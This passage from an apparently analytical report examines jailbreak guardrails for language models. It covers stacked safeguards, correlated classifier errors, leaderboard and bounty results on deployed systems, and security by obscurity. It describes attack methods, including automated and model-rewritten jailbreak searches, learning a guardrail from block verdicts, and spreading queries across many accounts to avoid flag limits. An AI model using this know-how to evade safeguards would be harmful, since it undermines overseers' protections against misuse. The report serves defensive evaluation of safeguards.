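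The second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, was weaker overall, but the guard model did little to stop it. The attack succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% of the time against the guard model. Of its 58 successes against the guard model, 55 were on attempts where the automated search had failed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the style of the prompts. The automated search reused a fixed set of framing sentences, and the guard model flagged the result as a jailbreak. The attacking model reworded the request itself until it looked harmless. Almost every other safeguard in the stack let through about as many of these reworded requests as the guard model, or more. The exception was the refusal prompt, which let through 7% but had been useless against the automated search.

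The refusal prompt and the guard model therefore had opposite strengths. Combining them might work well against both attacks, or the attacking model might find prompts that get past both. Tests of each safeguard on its own can't show which would happen.

### Attacking the assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the automated search succeeded 2.3% of the time. The guard model alone had allowed 3%, and the difference is too small to measure with 300 attempts. To get a clearer result, the researchers removed the guard model and attacked the other six together. They also assembled four pairs of safeguards. They compared each result with a prediction, the share of requests on which separate attacks had beaten every member of the stack:

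| Stack on Vicuna-7B | Predicted from separate attacks | Best member alone | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Text filter and scrambled copies | 59% | 65% | 66% |

None of the four pairs of guardrails did better than its stronger member alone. Combining all six lowered attack success to about 7 points below that of the best single guardrail, but the improvement predicted from separate tests was about 17 points. On Llama-2, the six-guardrail stack allowed 6.3% of attacks, compared with a prediction of 1.3%, and did no better than its best member.

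Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards, but luck in the search could explain much of it. With no safeguard, each run succeeded on 74% of requests, and the average correlation between two runs was 0.620. By the joint miss formula, two such runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests. The same method would therefore predict 67% for a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. This 7-point gap is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs.

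Whichever explanation is right, the prediction was too optimistic in every case where the test could detect a difference. A request that beat one safeguard and failed against another may have failed only because that search was unlucky, and a real attacker can search again.

### The price in harmless requests

A second guardrail usually adds false positives too. If guardrails A and B block shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless requests, a system that blocks whatever either one flags has a false positive rate of

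$$f_1 + f_2 - P(\text{both flag})$$

For false alarms, a high correlation is an advantage. Two guardrails that each block 1% of harmless requests together block 1.99% if their errors are independent, but only about 1.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The ideal second guardrail would miss different attacks than the first but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven-safeguard stack on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, a harder test than ordinary traffic. They counted a request as refused if a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna declined to answer it. Vicuna alone refused 8% of the requests, and Vicuna with the guard model refused 26%. When each of the seven safeguards was tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused in at least one of the tests. The full stack refused 83%.

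The stack refused 23 harmless requests that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. The requests were fixed and the result was the same in all three runs, so luck in a search cannot explain the gap. It probably arises because the refusal prompt and the scrambled copies both change what Vicuna receives, and together they make it more likely to refuse than either does alone. Two ordinary classifiers that only read the text would not interact in this way.

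Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack lowered attack success from 3% to 2.3% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. On another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

An operator willing to accept more false positives can lower the threshold on the first guardrail, which is simpler than adding a second. A fair comparison would test whether two guardrails stop more attacks than one when both setups block the same share of harmless traffic. The seven-safeguard experiment doesn't answer this because it allowed each added safeguard to increase the total share of harmless traffic blocked.

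*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports better results for combining defences. It tested 15 defences against published attacks with a fixed number of queries, discarding combinations that made the target model's ordinary answers much worse. No single defence was best in every case, but some combinations greatly reduced attack success with little loss of usefulness. The two results are compatible, because choosing a few defences that work can help, while stacking seven that mostly do nothing under attack adds a lot of overhead. The main comparison of attacks and defences used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, both old models that are easy to jailbreak.

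### What small, older target models can show

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards. The guard model and the text filters don't use the target model, so they would make the same decisions on a given prompt if the target were much better. But the probes read the target model's activations, so their results could change completely. A larger model's activations give a probe richer information, and the developer can train the probe on jailbreaks.

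The middle-layer probe shows the risk of choosing a second guardrail by how well it blocks plain requests. On Vicuna it blocked 89% of the harmful requests in plain form but none of the 300 prompts that the automated search had tailored to it. On Llama-2 it blocked about half of the tailored prompts, but only one of the 48 blocked requests had succeeded without any safeguard.

The method also stops working as systems improve. The attack on unguarded Llama-2 succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the correlations between repeated runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. A few requests could change these figures more than any real difference between safeguards would. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their analysis is informative only where safeguards sometimes fail, and they leave open how to measure diversity among strong ones. Their study gives good reasons to distrust estimates made by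 multiplying guardrails' individual miss rates, but it can't be used to estimate how often two guardrails on a 2026 commercial system miss the same attack.

### A probe paired with a separate classifier

The best evidence that a second guardrail can help on a current system comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues ran three classifiers on the same set of roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers: a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, a small separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and another separate classifier about a third the size of the Haiku one. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, as measured by the rank correlation between their scores.

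The researchers then combined the classifiers in pairs by averaging their logits. The probe and the Haiku classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below either one alone. Pairing the two separate classifiers helped only a little. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of the same set of ordinary conversations, so the better result did not come from blocking more harmless traffic.

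Averaging two classifiers' scores can let through an attack that one of them flags, if the other scores the text as very likely harmless. Blocking whatever either classifier flags would stop that attack, but averaging prevents many false alarms that only one classifier would raise.

The low correlation is a plausible reason for the improvement, since the probe uses the target model's internal computation and the Haiku classifier uses the text. But the probe was also more accurate than the smallest classifier, which was paired with the Haiku classifier in the other combination, and this may explain part of the improvement. The rank correlation also covers all the scores, including those of attacks that both classifiers catch easily. Two classifiers could rank those attacks differently and still miss the same few. The correlation between their misses at the chosen thresholds would show more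 directly whether one catches what the other misses.

The exchanges were also a fixed set that people had written to defeat earlier systems. Someone attacking the combination would look for prompts that fool both parts. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on the full production system, where the probe decides which exchanges reach the larger classifier. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade without a probe. The new rate is lower, but if the two systems were equally vulnerable, the new one would do at least this well by chance about half the time.

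### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many guardrails are fine-tuned language models, so two of them may make the same mistakes even if different companies made them. There is a lot of evidence that language models in general make the same mistakes, but it comes from question answering and judging, not from guardrails under attack.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

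This measure doesn't translate directly to guardrails. A guardrail can miss an attack only by labelling it safe, so two guardrails that miss the same attack would agree 100% of the time by this measure, however rarely such shared misses occurred. The finding suggests that models share misconceptions, but it gives no value for $r$.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to what a guardrail developer needs. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. For two classifiers with two possible labels and equal miss rates, it is the same as $r$. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared. If guardrails follow the same trend, replacing two weak guardrails with two strong ones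 would reduce each one's miss rate but increase the correlation, so the pair would improve less than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By the survey statisticians' correction for correlated attempts, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, so it is worth checking whether guardrails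 that write out their reasoning have the same problem.

Those judges took a majority vote, whereas a system that blocks on any flag fails only if every guardrail misses. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Multiplying their error rates predicts about 0.04 items, so this happened over a thousand times as often as it would if their errors were independent. Some of those items were probably ambiguous, since the correct label was the one most of 100 people chose. Each judge also erred about a third of the time, far more often than a good guardrail would on plain requests. The items were not chosen to fool the judges, and an attacker who searches for shared mistakes could make the correlation worse.

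A shared base model is a more specific danger. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to small models with 1 billion parameters and recorded how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts worked on each model. They then correlated the results for pairs of models:

| What the two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts that work |
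|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same original training data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Two models fine-tuned from the same base model were vulnerable to almost exactly the same jailbreaks. Training a new base model on the same data reduced this overlap, and changing the data as well had a much smaller additional effect. These were target models that learned to refuse, so the result applies to guardrails only by inference. It suggests that a second guardrail fine-tuned from the same base model as the first would catch little that the first misses, even if their developers used different random seeds.

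Guardrails built on different base models may still share weaknesses. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. Those prompts worked 93% as often against a model from a separate training run on the same data, and 92% as often against a model trained on different data. The most effective jailbreaks therefore worked against nearly every model in the experiment, and a second guardrail is most valuable if it can stop them.

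## What have black-box tests of deployed systems found?

Anthropic and OpenAI provide the target model and its guardrails as one product, so outside testers attack the model's training, the classifiers and the connecting software together. Several groups published such tests in 2026. They agree that some deployed systems are easy to jailbreak and others are hard, but they measure difficulty in different units, such as dollars, hours of work or successes per message.

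### 1,500 jailbreaks against four systems

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, sent the same 1,500 jailbreaks to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the companies' ordinary developer interfaces (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that give no reason for asking but have little or no legitimate use. The other half make the harmful purpose obvious. A guardrail that reacts mainly to stated intent could do well on the second half and badly on the first, so a jailbreak had to work on both.

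The jailbreaks combine 67 techniques, which the team adapted mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. All are static, meaning the team fixed the text, including any follow-up message, in advance.

Trying every jailbreak with every request on all four systems would have taken over two million attempts, so the team first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that system and domain if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on 24 more requests with the same cut-off, then tried those that passed on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. The screening probably missed very few universal jailbreaks, since one with a true success rate of 75% would pass the eight-request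 test about 97% of the time.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none. Updates did not always help, though. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where the expert's set had found ten for Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. These results are for the systems of July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer flagship models.

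The jailbreaks accounted for nearly all of the answers the team obtained. When it sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

Automated graders scored the answers strictly. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any system, but it can't be the whole reason, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks scored at least 75% in biology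 on Grok 4.3.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI's headline cost per universal jailbreak is $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the cost of the random search on that system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total costs of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 is enough to develop an attack that works in every domain tested. This overstates the result, because the figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had none in biology.

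An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and ten small variations on one idea are little better than one. Timm and colleagues therefore make a second estimate. It assumes an attacker who picks candidates at random, tries each on 8 requests, and tests the promising ones on 103, enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85%. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\big[8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8)\big] \cdot \frac{n}{\sum_v w_v} \cdot R$$

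Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of an attempt, $\bar{s}$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-request screen, and $n$ is the number of candidates. The weight $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, discounted if the jailbreak is less than 90% reliable. $R$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful candidates share most of their techniques, because a search is less likely to find one particular idea than any of ten different ones.

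Suppose that an attempt costs 5 cents and 5% of candidates pass the screen. Testing a candidate then takes 12.75 attempts on average, or about 64 cents. If the weights of 1,000 candidates add up to 10, the attacker works through about 100 of them, for $64. If the successes overlap enough to make $R$ equal to 2, the cost doubles to about $128. The published estimates are of this order:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
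|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by both methods, but the methods give different results for Grok's weakest domain. The launch post gives $24 for cyber, its lowest figure, while in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar to one another or only just reached 75%, since the second method penalises both.

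For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is a lower bound of $14,200 in every domain. If none of $n$ candidates works, the true share that work could still be as high as about $3/n$, so an attacker might need only about $n/3$ tries on average. The bound therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the system. A tester who tried ten times as many candidates and still found nothing could report a bound ten times as high for the same guardrail. The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

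The bound is $14,200 for all twelve combinations of system and domain where the random search found nothing. It stays the same if the attacker skips the eight-request screen, although skipping the screen raises the median estimate for Grok from $164 to $925. Since the formula includes both the price and the number of attempts, $14,200 looks like a common cap. It is not evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong.

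These figures are not market prices, and they exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which the attacker is assumed to already have. Changing the assumptions moved the dollar amounts a lot but never changed the order of the systems, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

### What worked, and what FAR.AI left out

The expert relied on a few techniques that raised success rates, while many of the random search's attempts used techniques that made no difference or lowered them. Some techniques helped against both Grok and Gemini in every domain, and others helped only in certain combinations. The expert's jailbreaks also tended to work in more domains. Yet the expert and the random search did best against nearly the same pairings of system and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings (two systems and five domains). Timm and colleagues conclude that the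 expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

Every jailbreak was run against all four systems, so the leaderboard also shows whether jailbreaks transfer from one system to another. None of the 385 expert jailbreaks that were universal on Grok 4.5 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A determined attacker would revise an attack in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that do this, because running such a search for each of their jailbreaks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods are most useful against the strongest systems, where static attacks stop making progress. When Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, attack success rates passed 90% for most of them, though most had originally reported rates near zero. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini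 3.1 Pro were weak in July, because a stronger attack could only make them look worse. For the other two systems it sets a minimum standard, which is how FAR.AI presents it.

### People against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its own system with people, who can adapt their attacks. Invited testers failed to find a universal jailbreak for a very strict prototype. Anthropic then put a guarded Claude model online in February 2025 and challenged the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Over five days, participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

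Cunningham and colleagues then ran bounty programmes on the four systems they described in January 2026. The red-teamers knew the eight questions and worked from the system's responses, much as a customer could. An answer that stopped partway might also show them roughly which passage the classifier had flagged. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack drew detailed answers to more than five questions. The intervals below assume that the finds were independent of one another:

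| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

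All four intervals overlap. The production system has the lowest rate, but if it were as vulnerable as the oldest one, it would still have a rate this low about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a difference this large from the oldest system about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the answer together with the prompt helped, but almost no evidence for any ranking among the three newer systems. Even "moderate" is a slight overstatement, because one skilled person may account for several finds.

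The test conditions also changed. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier and the first cascade guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model mattered much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness. For the cascade, they also changed the questions and the bounty payments. Harder questions or a smaller reward would lower the discovery rate even if the classifier had not improved.

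Another possible measure is how long an attack takes to find. Red-teamers found four attacks that made the oldest system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and each took 27 hours on average. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The red-teamers reported these hours themselves, and a single attack can't establish a typical time.

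Bounty participants found no attack that made the first cascade answer all the questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty results alone made the system look more robust than it was. Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, a strong result for a system that refuses only 0.05% of traffic. But the first cascade's history suggests that this result may also depend on who the red-teamers were and what tools they had.

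### Break rates and expert hours

More recent systems appear in the tracker run by Gray Swan, a company that organises public jailbreaking contests and uses them as a source of attacks for its benchmarks. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the system's safeguards, for requests about chemical and biological weapons:

| System, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
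| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for an earlier OpenAI system. A jailbreak that works on one request in fifty adds to the break rate but is far below 75%. The break rate matters to an attacker who wants one particular answer, while an amateur who needs help with every step of a long project needs something close to a universal jailbreak.

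In Gray Swan's November contest, thousands of people attacked models without knowing which model was which. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates partly reflect the contestants' behavior, because contestants chose which models to spend time on.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to jailbreak AI systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies reports that the institute has jailbroken every frontier system it has tested. In his comparison, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributes the increase to engineering effort rather than smarter models, and he reports that scores on capability benchmarks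 explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

He also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed systems. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a guardrail, leaving only the model's own training to resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports an extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

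UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, before any of the four systems on FAR.AI's leaderboard. AISI's experts, who adapt their attacks and keep trying, eventually broke every system they tested. This is still a reason to doubt that a zero on the leaderboard means a system would withstand such attacks.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

The software-vulnerability jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in June 2026 would probably not have counted on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but it led to the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government responded on 12 June by barring non-US citizens from Fable 5 and from Mythos, the version without Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic offers to trusted organisations. Anthropic could not tell which users were US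 citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier, and the model returned the next day.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious work than other public models. The government evidently considered the risk serious enough to act within three days of the release. Late that month, it also asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar concerns.

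FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the repair, so its finding of zero universal jailbreaks applies to the system with the new classifier. The original system might also have scored zero, because a technique that unlocks one kind of security task can fail on most of the 72 cyber requests, which also cover malware, data theft and denial-of-service attacks. Counting only universal jailbreaks would then miss the kind of failure that worried the government.

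When Anthropic brought the model back, it asked for a shared industry framework for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies still dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them, and don't promise to act. Independent researchers may hesitate to report anything, because probing for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, similarly finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

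In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its scale for rating jailbreaks by capability, range and ease of use. Ferreira likens it to CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. On this scale, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably rate low for range, and the dispute would be about how much capability it added. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 would rate high for range and ease of use. Their capability rating is unknown, because Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. Such a scale can make a disagreement more precise, but it can settle one only if the finder and the developer have comparable evidence on all three points. At present, the developer usually has more evidence.

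### What these results say about the classifiers

If a jailbreak gets harmful answers from the whole system to 75% of requests, the guardrail must have let at least 75% of them through. A failed attempt doesn't show that the guardrail blocked it, since the target model may have refused.

FAR.AI recorded how often each system blocked plain requests before the target model generated anything. These are averages over the two halves of the request set:

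| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

All four systems blocked most biology requests, and biology is the one domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini. The guardrails may explain these results, but the developers may also have trained the target models harder to refuse biology requests. The graders also missed more real successes in biology than in any other domain.

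A system that blocks more plain requests early isn't always more robust to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few plain requests about chemical weapons, nuclear material or explosives, yet it had no universal jailbreak in those domains. Its target model may have refused, or a classifier may have stopped answers after the model began to write, which the table doesn't count. Grok blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, but some jailbreaks worked on at least 75% of the same requests, so its guardrail caught a smaller share of those disguised requests than of the plain ones.

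A tester can separate the model from its classifiers only if the developer allows it. OpenAI allowed this for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one underlying model in several configurations, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. The system refused every request in a benchmark about evading screening when all its safeguards were on, but an early version of the model rarely refused with the classifiers off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

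A customer running this benchmark would have measured 100% refusals before and after the repair, with no way of knowing that nearly all the protection in the early version came from the classifiers. Anyone who got past them would have met little further resistance. The test covers refusals on a single benchmark, so it doesn't show how hard the classifiers would have been to jailbreak. Separate counts of interface and model refusals, such as those Artificial Analysis publishes, can't replace a test with the classifiers off, because they don't show what the model would have done with a blocked request.

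Deployed systems also change without notice. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio repeatedly sent 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores hardly changed, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. An outsider could not tell from these results whether Anthropic had moved a threshold, retrained a classifier or changed the target model.

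## How much protection does hiding the classifier add?

Outsiders can rarely explain changes like this one, because AI companies keep the weights, scores and thresholds of their guardrails private. This secrecy also makes an attacker's work harder, but the usual view in computer security has long been that developers should not count it as part of the protection.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that it would cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later put this as "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key, which the users can change, has to stay secret. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), most security researchers now accept a broad version of the principle, although companies still often resist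 it.

Guardrail designs are often public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their classifier systems, and anyone can download Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. If a company uses an open guardrail unchanged, attackers can practise against an exact copy on their own computers, where the company can't detect them.

A guardrail is also less suitable as a secret than an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on a secret if the developer can easily replace the secret and users cannot extract it by sending queries. An encryption key meets both conditions. A guardrail is harder to replace because the developer has to train a new one, which may make the same mistakes if it learns from the same examples.

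The benefit of secrecy is hard to measure. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a model can do well on a robustness test either because few inputs fool it or because those inputs are hard to find. A developer who has tested a guardrail only with its design hidden cannot tell how much protection would remain if the design leaked.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, add an argument about incentives. Suppose finding a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 3 to an honest researcher, and examining a closed system costs 5 while examining an open one costs nothing. Only the criminal then has a reason to examine the closed system. Park and Park prove a more general version with many hackers and systems. In equilibrium, when there are enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its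 flaws found first by someone who will exploit them.

"Open" in their model includes paying researchers for their findings and promising not to sue them, so a company that hides its guardrail's weights but runs a bounty programme is partly open. They also model the difficulty of examining a closed system only as a cost, with no separate term for the chance that the owner notices the search.

### The case for hiding it anyway

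Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it operates. They object to relying mainly on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security.

Hiding a guardrail's weights may add a lot of protection, at least for a while, because nobody has built a guardrail that reliably withstands an attacker who has them. By contrast, hiding the algorithm adds little to good encryption, which remains practically unbreakable after the algorithm is published.

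Hiding the classifier mainly helps by preventing attackers from privately testing millions of prompts against it, as they could if they had the weights. Instead, they have to send prompts to the company, which can record every one, or develop the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. McKenzie and colleagues suggest making transfer less likely by training the guardrail on private data or building it from an unpublished base model.

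Hiding only the classifier's design may add less protection, since most of Nasr and colleagues' success against the prompt-injection defence MELON did not depend on knowing how it worked. The remaining questions are how much an attacker can learn through the interface and what the company does in the meantime.

### What a blocked user still learns

Every query returns at least one bit: the guardrail either blocked the text or let it through.

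How much the attacker learns from that bit depends on how predictable it was. If the guardrail blocks a share $b$ of the attacker's attempts, the average information in a verdict, measured in bits, is

$$H(b) = -b\log_2 b - (1-b)\log_2(1-b)$$

If the attacker sees only whether each attempt was blocked, a reply carries on average 1 bit of information when the guardrail blocks half of the attempts, 0.08 bits when it blocks 99%, and 0.01 bits when it blocks 99.9%. An attacker facing a strong guardrail therefore learns almost nothing from most replies.

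The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that verdicts alone were enough to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. The attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries, respectively, and triggered a great many flags. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the answers from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to approximate their guardrails, achieving a rule-matching rate above 0.92 while spending less than $85 on fees.

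A company can make its replies less informative to attackers. McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which component stopped a request, for example by having the target model write the refusal when a classifier fires. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "response steering", which adjusts how Claude responds to some prompts in real time to prevent harmful output. This could make it less obvious that a prompt was flagged than a standard block message would.

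The wording of a reply can't completely hide the classifier's verdict, because an attacker who receives a useful answer knows that the attempt worked. Vague replies also leave legitimate users unsure whether to rephrase a question, appeal or give up.

### How many flags an attacker collects

Suppose that a guardrail blocks each attempt with the same probability $b$, independently of the others, that every block raises a flag, and that every attempt it misses succeeds. The attacker then collects an average of $b/(1-b)$ flags before the first success. If the company closes an account at its tenth flag, an attacker with $N$ accounts succeeds with probability $1 - b^{10N}$:

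| Block rate | Average flags before first success | Chance of success with 1 account | Chance of success with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 99 | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1% | 63% |

If the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, the ten-flag limit stops nine in ten attackers who have a single account and almost none who have a hundred. An attacker who learns from each failure would succeed after fewer flags than the table shows.

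The company can't lower the limit far, because harmless users get flagged too. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests gets two flags on average and has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching ten. A chemist whose questions set off the guardrail 1% of the time would get about 20 flags from the same number of requests and almost certainly lose the account.

An attacker can also abandon each account after two flags, so that no account has more flags than the ordinary user with 2,000 requests. At a 99% block rate, an average search draws 99 flags and so needs about 50 accounts. Spreading queries across accounts also weakens rate limits. At a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day, a search of 660,000 queries takes almost two years with one account but less than a week with 100.

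Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many jailbreakers Anthropic caught or how many came back under another name.

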